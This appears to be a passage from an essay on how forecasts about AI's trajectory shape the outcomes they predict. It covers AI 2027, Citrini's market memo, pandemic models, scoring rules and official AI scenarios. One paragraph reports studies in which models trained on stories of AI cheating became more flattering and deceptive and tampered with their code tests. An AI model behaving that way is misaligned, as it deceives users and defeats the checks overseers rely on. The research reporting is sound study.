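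Krishnan's complaint about the title is reasonable. The authors chose a name that made the scenario easy to remember but also easy to misread, and they benefited from its being memorable. The complaint is less fair to the revisions. Forecasters should update in public, and in April 2026 the authors moved their dates earlier again after AI had improved faster than their model projected. But the episode resembles the later history of RCP8.5. Opponents of regulation could point to a date the authors seemed to have abandoned, and didn't need to address the argument that AI might be dangerous whenever it arrives.

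Some readers may have acted on the dates in *AI 2027* before those dates were revised. A student who expects AGI in 2027 might skip graduate school, and a donor might spend everything now. Those decisions are hard to reverse when the date moves to 2030, just as Australian borrowers couldn't undo their mortgages when interest rates rose before 2024. Nobody seems to have counted how many people made such choices because of the forecast.

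### Citrini's memo and the stock market

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", by its founder, James van Geelen, and the investor Alap Shah. It opens with a statement that it is a scenario and not a prediction. The rest is written as a memo from June 2028, looking back on a crisis. In the memo, American unemployment is 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38 percent from its peak in October 2026.

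The crisis happens because AI works well. Companies replace office workers with AI, and the laid-off workers spend less. Sales fall, so companies try to protect their profits by buying more AI and laying off more people. AI agents that shop for the cheapest option also take business from delivery apps such as DoorDash and avoid the fees that card companies charge. Then borrowers who used to be well paid begin to miss their mortgage payments.

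How bad this gets depends on how much more companies cut for every $100 of lost wages. If they cut another $50, the total loss is $100 + $50 + $25 and so on, or $200. If they cut another $80, the total is $500, and at $100 or more the cuts never end. Citrini described the process as having no natural brake, which amounts to assuming a figure close to or above $100. A government that paid generous unemployment benefits or cut interest rates would reduce that figure.

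On Monday, 23 February, the S&P 500 fell by about 1 percent. American Express and DoorDash, both named in the memo, each fell by roughly 7 percent, and Visa, Mastercard and the investment firm Blackstone fell by several percent.

Tariffs could explain the fall in the index. The previous Friday, the Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs. He announced a new 10 percent tariff on imports from around the world the same day and raised it to 15 percent on Saturday. Monday was the first chance for American investors to trade on that news as well as on the memo. IBM's shares lost about 13 percent, but this was after Anthropic announced that its AI could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many of IBM's customers still use.

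Tariffs are a much weaker explanation for the falls in American Express and DoorDash shares, because a card company and a food delivery app import very little. Both fell about six percentage points more than the market on the first trading day after the memo, which had explained why AI would hurt each of them. The memo probably did move their share prices. This is the closest thing to a clean test in the history of AI trajectory documents, similar to the study of oil shares after the 2009 *Nature* article on unburnable fossil fuels. However, investors had already been nervous about AI's effect on software companies for several weeks, which makes the test less clean.

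The memo also contained hardly any new information. It reported no lost customer or unpublished statistic, and anyone could have worked out that AI agents might avoid card fees. Investors may have realised something they had overlooked. Or they may have sold because they expected other readers to sell, in which case prices could have fallen even if nobody believed the memo.

The S&P 500 recovered most of the loss on Tuesday. Four days later, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and oil dominated the markets for weeks, so it is impossible to tell how long the memo affected prices.

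Citadel Securities, a trading firm, published a rebuttal that week, "The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis". Its strategist Frank Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were up about 11 percent on a year earlier, although programmers should have been among the first to lose their jobs. Surveys showed no sudden jump in AI use at work. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, and then slowly again. If companies did try to replace most office workers at once, Flight argued, demand for computing power would drive up its price until people were cheaper for many tasks.

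The last point is the strongest, because it describes the brake that Citrini said was missing. The figures on job advertisements are less reassuring, since they cover early 2026 and the memo was about 2027 and 2028. Flight's readers had just lost money and wanted to know whether to sell, so his rebuttal could move prices too.

Citrini's memo would be self-fulfilling only if it led to layoffs or reduced people's spending. A fall in share prices is not the crisis it described. On 26 February the payments company Block said it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, gave AI as the reason. Block must have planned cuts on that scale before the memo came out four days earlier. However, its shares jumped after the announcement, and other executives would have noticed.

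AI shares fell in October 2026, the month in which the market peaks in Citrini's memo. Hedgeweek attributed the fall to investors' worries about high valuations and the cost of financing data centers. In the memo, shares fall because AI is so capable that it destroys consumers' incomes. Investors in October had nearly the opposite fear, that AI would not earn enough to pay for itself.

### Forecasts that AI models learn from

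Unlike oil scenarios and interest rate projections, AI trajectory documents can become training data for the systems they describe. Developers train language models to predict text from the internet, including stories in which an AI deceives the people who built it, and a model may learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. In January 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested this by training models on invented documents that discussed reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating, but contained no examples to copy. Models trained on documents describing Claude, Anthropic's model, as often cheating became more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and occasionally tampered with the tests for their code. Further training of the kind that companies normally use removed the worst of these effects. A year later, in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained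 models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the training text described AI behaving badly or well. Additional stories of bad behavior made the models choose harmful actions somewhat more often in test questions. Additional stories of good behavior had a much larger effect, cutting the rate from 45 to 9 percent, and part of the difference survived later training. These experiments show that writing about AI can change how models behave, at least in small models trained on a great many such documents. It is less clear whether *AI 2027* has changed any model's behavior, because one scenario is a minute fraction of a large model's training text, even with all the articles and arguments about it. The experiments also suggest that developers can do more to improve models' behavior by adding accounts of AI behaving well than forecasters could by not publishing their concerns.

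## What authors of AI trajectory documents can do

Vice President Vance read *AI 2027* and wondered what China would do, although its authors had wanted readers to think about slowing down. Authors can't control how an official reads their work, but they can often foresee it. Before publishing, they can list the readers who could change the outcome and ask what each one believes now, what each would do after reading the document, and which way that would move events.

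### Listing the readers

Usually, only a small part of a forecast's audience can affect the outcome it describes. Van Basshuysen argues in *Performative Power in Science* that a forecast's power to change its subject depends on how many people it reaches, how far they accept it, and how relevant it is to them. A prediction that a cryptocurrency will soar won't affect the price if it reaches only people who would never buy one, even if they all believe it.

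Suppose an author is about to forecast that AI investment will be higher than most people expect. The list might begin like this:

| Reader | Believes now | Might do | Effect on AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund managers and lenders | steady growth | finance more data centers | up, within months |
| Electric utilities | many requests won't turn into projects | build more capacity | up, after several years |
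| Legislators | there is time to wait | restrict permits or require safety tests | down, after a year or more |
| Foreign governments | they are keeping pace | subsidise their own companies | up |

Surveys, analysts' forecasts and share prices can help with the second column. The third is guesswork unless the author asks readers. One cheap test is to show a draft to a few dozen officials and investors, with a later date or a lower figure in half of the copies, and ask them all what they would do. People don't always do what they say, and an investor who sees a draft could trade on it, but the test would catch the more obvious misreadings. If most of the officials respond by talking about beating China, the author can rewrite the document before publishing it.

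Authors can also test the headline, since many readers will see nothing else. Any list of who might react to the document should include rival forecasters, whose replies may push readers in the opposite direction. Citadel Securities, for example, answered Citrini's memo within a week.

### An invented example

Suppose that AI investment next year will be $800 billion if the author publishes nothing, and that readers currently expect $700 billion. As in the earlier example of the power plants, readers react to the difference between the forecast *f* and what they expected, so

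outcome = 800 + *b*(*f* − 700).

Investors have a response of 0.3, which means they invest another $3 billion for every $10 billion of surprise. Regulators have a response of −0.2, which means they react to the same surprise with rules that reduce investment by $2 billion. If both groups respond, *b* is 0.1.

| Who responds | *b* | Fixed-point forecast | Added by investors | Removed by regulation |
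|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors only (0.3) | 0.3 | 843 | 43 | 0 |
| Regulators only (−0.2) | −0.2 | 783 | 0 | 17 |
| Both | 0.1 | 811 | 33 | 22 |
| Both, more strongly (0.9 and −0.8) | 0.1 | 811 | 100 | 89 |

In the last two rows, the author publishes the same figure, the figure comes true, and the net effect of publication is only $11 billion. In the last row, the forecast led investors to add $100 billion and regulators to block $89 billion, probably at different companies and in different places. Someone who checked only the total would wrongly conclude that the forecast hardly mattered.

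The two effects are also unlikely to occur at the same time, because investors can act in weeks while a law may take years. If the author publishes 811 and regulators do nothing before the year ends, the outcome is 833 with the weaker responses and 900 with the stronger ones.

The response figures are the hardest to estimate. An author can estimate the 800 from companies' orders and budgets, and the 700 from a survey, but estimating the 0.3 requires knowing how investors would have reacted to a different forecast. Authors can seldom learn this from past data, because a forecast and the facts behind it usually change together. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed, for a simple model, that the extra squared error from ignoring the reaction grows with the square of the change in the forecast, so an author who moves a date by four years risks sixteen times as much of this error as one who moves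 it by one year.

When responses are weak, correcting the figure makes little difference, because the gap between 800 and 811 is far smaller than the likely error in the 800 itself. The exercise is more useful for finding out who will act, and who will lose money if the forecast is wrong.

### What happened to the pandemic modellers

Epidemiologists faced these problems in March 2020, with only days to think about them. On 16 March a team at Imperial College London published Report 9, which projected that Britain's existing measures against Covid-19 would leave hospitals with far more critically ill patients than beds. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) traced the report's influence through three channels.

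The report reached the government's scientific advisers first. Earlier in March they had given ministers a range of options. They first discussed the report on 16 March, and two days later they made a single recommendation, to close schools immediately. The philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests that a graph may have first shown some of them how large the gap was between projected patients and available beds. Ministers dropped their previous strategy straight after the report and adopted almost all the measures it recommended within days.

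The third channel was the public. People in many places reduced their contacts before governments told them to, but they may have been reacting to other news. Van Basshuysen and colleagues call this part of their case more speculative. The evidence that the model influenced ministers is stronger than the evidence that any AI trajectory document has influenced decisions, because the ministers' decisions matched the recommendations and followed within days. But hospitals in northern Italy were already overwhelmed, which would have alarmed ministers even without a model.

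The public's reaction also caused a technical problem. The model's results were especially sensitive to how far social distancing would reduce contacts. That depends on how frightened people are, and the model's own projections could frighten them. Report 9 gave separate projections for different policies, but not for different levels of public alarm.

Critics later compared the projections for weak measures with the actual number of deaths and called the model too pessimistic. This was unfair, since the government had adopted stronger measures. But such criticism can make later warnings less credible, even when the first one worked. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think the controversy may have contributed to the government's refusal of a short lockdown that its advisers requested in autumn 2020.

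### Conditions, probabilities and a way out

People who forecast AI's trajectory can make their forecasts conditional on policy, as the Imperial team did. They can give one figure for a world where Congress passes a licensing law and another for a world where it doesn't. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates the benefit with a simplified epidemic. In this example, a forecast of many cases always leads to social distancing, which prevents them, and a forecast of few cases always leads to inaction, which results in many. No single forecast of the number of cases can be right, but a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is right whatever the government does.

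They prove that this works reliably only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the stated condition. A forecast of AI investment conditional on a licensing law doesn't qualify, because investors can read it and act on it too. The author could add conditions for investors and foreign governments, but three yes-or-no conditions require eight forecasts. The approach also fails when readers ignore the condition, as they did with RCP8.5. And nobody can check the forecasts for policies that governments don't adopt, so a careless author's mistakes in them can go unnoticed.

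Another solution is to forecast only the near future. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid forecasters who kept to periods too short for new policies to have much effect. Someone writing about AI could similarly forecast benchmark scores for the next three months, though most readers want to know about the next ten years.

Publishing several scenarios with probabilities can stop readers from treating one vivid story as the expected future. Climate researchers never settled whether to assign probabilities to scenarios, but AI authors have less reason to leave them out, because many already publish their median dates. The probability of a whole story is especially informative. If a story has ten steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 11 percent. Probabilities can also influence readers, as in the earlier example of two governments drawn into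 a race.

Having several scenarios also helps only if they differ in the right respects. *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Mander and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of more than 80 British energy scenarios from 2000 to 2009. Only one considered energy demand as low as it was in 2022. Many had coal plants with carbon capture running at scale by then, but Britain never built any, and renewables grew faster than in most of the scenarios. A reader who compared dozens of these scenarios would have felt well informed but been unprepared for what happened. People who write AI scenarios could easily repeat this if they know one another and use the same few trend lines, so at least one scenario should come from somebody who disagrees with them.

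A scenario in which people heed the warning gives officials an alternative to panicking or racing. *AI 2027* and the International Energy Agency's 2026 outlook both include one. Report 9 is the best evidence that this can work, since it projected the effects of specific measures and ministers adopted most of them. However, ministers in an epidemic have unusually strong reasons to act. Writing such a scenario well takes as much work as writing the disaster, and the author has to say what people ought to do, which some readers will see as lobbying. The scenario can also make readers complacent, as critics feared about carbon removal, if its good outcome depends on something nobody has built yet, such as a reliable way to check what another country's AI chips are doing.

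### Interests, timing and revisions

Readers can discount a forecast if they know that its author profits when people believe it. Disclosing this is easy, but it doesn't always help. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the exaggeration.

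Disclosure can also lead readers to reject a good forecast. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (Göke, Weibezahn and von Hirschhausen, 2021) reports that some researchers avoided citing an environmental group's energy scenario because it would not "look serious", though they did not doubt its quality. If an author runs a fund, a promise not to trade the affected shares for three months after publication would be more useful than a disclosure. It would remove the quickest way to profit from a reaction, but the author could still gain from a lasting rise in prices or from new clients.

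Authors can also choose when to publish and who sees the document first. Citrini's Sunday release gave American investors time to read the whole memo before trading, but it didn't prevent a sell-off. A private briefing lets officials prepare before a forecast moves markets, but it gives a few people information they can trade on, and it may leak. Karl Popper pointed out that secrecy may achieve little, since others can work out the same forecast.

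A bigger drawback of limited circulation is that fewer people can find the mistakes. By van Basshuysen's summary, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in 2010 that countries with public debt above 90 percent of national income consistently had negative growth. Politicians cited the claim to support spending cuts. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, and his co-authors found a spreadsheet error and other flaws in the paper. If it took three years to correct a famous public paper, a private one might never be corrected. Limited circulation makes most sense for details that would help an attacker, which an author can usually leave out of the public version.

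Authors who revise their forecasts on a schedule can't time a new date for maximum effect. If they also explain each change, readers can tell whether AI progress slowed, the author found a mistake, or governments acted on the warning. These explanations have very different implications, but a headline saying that the predicted catastrophe will come later would look the same in all three cases. A schedule also has drawbacks, because investors will prepare for each revision and authors have to publish even when they have little to add. Bernanke made a similar complaint about the Fed's dot plot.

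Authors can make revisions less surprising by saying in advance what would change their minds. For example, they could write that the forecast will move a year earlier if the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months instead of every seven. Readers could then make much of the revision themselves. To do this, authors need to know which assumptions produce their dates. Göke and colleagues describe a critique of energy scenarios from IIASA, a research institute near Vienna. Bill Keepin, who worked there, found that simple calculations from a few assumptions largely reproduced the results of the institute's complicated model, and that small changes in those assumptions altered the results. A page listing the equivalent assumptions for AI would be more useful to most readers than the full model.

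### Keeping a record

A public log of decisions that cite the document would help the author estimate readers' responses when making the next forecast, though it would not limit the document's influence. Each entry could record who made the decision, when, and whether it was planned before the document came out. The log should also record what readers expected just before publication, since nobody can reconstruct that reliably afterwards.

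The log would miss anyone who acted on the document without citing it publicly, like the analyst who trusted Aschenbrenner when AI shares fell. It would also include people who cited the document to justify a decision they had already made. Authors have a motive to exaggerate their influence, because donors and clients like to see it, so an outsider should keep the log. Keeping it would take a few hours a month, and none of the other measures produces as much evidence for so little money.

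Anyone who publishes a warning should also state, when they publish it, what would show that it worked. Suppose an author warns that by 2029 an AI company will lose control of one of its systems unless companies monitor their systems much more closely. If most companies follow the advice and avoid trouble, but the few that ignore it have serious incidents, the warning was probably useful. If nobody follows the advice and nothing happens, the author was wrong. If everybody follows it and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the warning was needed, and the author should say so in advance.

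Joseph Friedman and colleagues, who compared Covid models, suggested a related test for policy models. They would judge a model by the difference it projected between acting and not acting, rather than by how closely its no-action projection matched what happened. This is a fairer way to judge a successful warning, but it still requires an estimate of what would have happened without the policy. An author can also defeat the purpose of stating conditions by making them so loose that any outcome satisfies them.

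### Why accuracy scores can reward steering

Forecasters who keep score usually do it with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives an honest forecast the best expected score. Squared error is an example. The guarantee assumes that the forecast can't affect the event. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the average squared error is

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first part is the forecaster's mistake, and the second is the unpredictability of the event, which is greatest when its probability is 50 percent. An influential forecaster can lower the second part too, as in the earlier coin example.

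Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a forecaster can get a better accuracy score by lying. Suppose a minister always chooses the policy with the better forecast. Policy A has a 50 percent chance of success and policy B has 25 percent. If the forecaster is honest, the minister chooses A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster says that A has only a 20 percent chance, the minister chooses B, and the expected squared error falls to 0.19. The minister has chosen the worse policy, and nobody discovers the lie because A is never tried.

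*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing to another proper rule doesn't solve the problem, because under mild assumptions the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. For a yes-or-no event scored by squared error, the gap between the forecast and the real chance can be as large as half the strength of the reaction. If every ten-point rise in the forecast raises the real chance by two points, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by up to ten points. In the paper's simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common.

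Scores are also little help in choosing between several forecasts that would each be accurate if published. In another of their examples, a newspaper predicts the probability of a bank run, and publishing a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would make that the actual probability. The forecasts of 10 and 90 percent have the same expected squared error, so a newspaper judged only by that score has no reason to prefer 10 percent, which would probably save the bank.

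Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring forecasts of yes-or-no events arbitrarily close to a fixed point if the strength of the reaction has a known limit. But these rules reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a forecaster might earn millions for precision near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, added audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and found a simple class of rules that removes the reward for manipulation in that model.

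Boeken and colleagues have two other proposals. One rewards the forecaster mainly for how well the minister's decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. The forecaster then wants the minister to choose the better policy, but everyone has to agree on what a good result is. The other estimates the unpredictable part of the error and subtracts it, so that it penalizes forecasters only for their own mistakes. For yes-or-no events, this needs at least two comparable outcomes for every policy that decision-makers adopt. A hospital can supply these, but the development of advanced AI can't, because it will happen only once.

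Competition between forecasters is more promising for public documents. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proved that the incentive to steer disappears when forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, for example if each earns her own score minus her rival's. Steering the minister towards a more predictable policy makes forecasting easier for both, so neither gains an advantage. Oesterheld and colleagues also found that prices in a prediction market come close to a fixed point if each trader is small, because no trader can gain much by moving the forecast.

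Nobody pays AI forecasters by such formulas, but scorecards like those for Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo affect their reputations similarly. A scorecard that counts only accuracy rewards an author who helps start a race and then predicts it correctly, and penalises one whose warning prevents a disaster. Scorers could reduce this problem by giving more weight to questions the document could hardly have affected, and by grading conditional forecasts only when their conditions are met.

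### The case for trying to influence readers

Some authors want to change the future and see no reason to limit their effect on it. Van Basshuysen and colleagues compare a pandemic model to a doctor's warning that a patient will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he keeps smoking and drinking. If the patient stops and survives, nobody says the doctor made a bad prediction. They argue that influence, like accuracy, can be a kind of success for a model. But they would consider influence only when judging the model afterwards, and modellers should not adjust their results to get the reaction they want.

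Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard argue that influence is never a legitimate purpose for a model, because scientists who use models this way impose their own values on people who think they are getting neutral information. Ortmann sets out this objection in *Performative Paternalism* (2025). In *Austinian model evaluation* (2023), van Basshuysen replies that changing the world is a proper purpose for a model in some fields, as when economists design a market, and that people can judge such a model by whether it had the intended effect.

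Authors sometimes have no neutral option. Jakob Ortmann and Walter Veit point out that one can model climate policy either as a contest that every country loses or as a problem of cooperation. If both models fit and are equally self-fulfilling, they would choose the cooperation model. An author describing relations between the United States and China has a similar choice. Ortmann and Veit's argument is sound when the evidence is balanced, but an author who thinks a race is more likely should say so.

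If careful authors stop publishing, officials will still read forecasts from chip makers, AI companies and investment funds, all of which benefit from particular conclusions. The Federal Reserve's chair can say less because colleagues with the same legal duties can speak instead, but an AI researcher has no such colleagues. Van Basshuysen argues that the real danger is a forecast with more influence than its evidence justifies. On that view, the remedy is to have more forecasters with different views, even if this increases the total influence of forecasts.

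Publishing a softened forecast is worse than publishing none. An author who expects superhuman AI in 2028 but publishes 2032 to avoid a panic misleads everyone who plans around the date, and readers who find out will trust the next forecast less. Correcting for a predictable reaction is different because the author still publishes the outcome they expect. In the investment example, the author expects 811 and can print the 800 beside it with an explanation. Authors can also honestly consider how readers will react when choosing the title, the accompanying advice and the order of publication, as long as they don't change the figures to get a better reaction.

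### Official AI scenarios

Public bodies have begun to publish AI scenarios, giving officials an alternative to documents by activists and investors. In February 2026 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published four scenarios of how AI might develop by 2030. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, offer them as a baseline for analysing later developments. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the scenarios range from stalled to accelerated progress and contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026.

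Britain's Government Office for Science followed with five scenarios. They range from slower progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off with large economic effects, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes them as tools for testing policy, not predictions. The office worked on them with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry, and hopes departments will use them as a "shared baseline", meaning a common starting point for the whole government rather than a single scenario that assumes no new policy.

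The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, worked on *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026) with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. Independent groups are doing similar work. In *Advanced AI* (2025), Özcan, Juijn and colleagues wrote five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. That centre drew on Shell's energy scenarios and the socioeconomic pathways used by the IPCC.

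Shared scenarios stop each department from choosing the future that best suits its budget, but they also lead departments to make the same mistakes at the same time. Seattle's separate forecast probably helped it avoid the region's mistake in the 1970s. Government sponsorship can also narrow the range of scenarios. Researchers at a workshop held by Gharde and colleagues said that the departments that commissioned early British energy studies had shaped the studies' assumptions. This was the opinion of only ten experts, but it would help explain why so many of the scenarios made the same errors. A government that is counting on AI for economic growth may find it awkward to publish a scenario in which AI disappoints, so it is encouraging that both the British and OECD sets include slow progress.

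Britain's five scenarios also include a middle one, unlike the OECD's four. Officials may be tempted to take the middle scenario as a best guess, as Shell's managers were. Göke and colleagues recommend involving citizens as well as experts, and Britain's earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* included research on what the public thought of its scenarios.

GO-Science is better placed than any private author to find out how its scenarios affect decisions, because its main readers are other government departments. It could ask each department once a year which plans it had changed because of the scenarios, and publish the answers.
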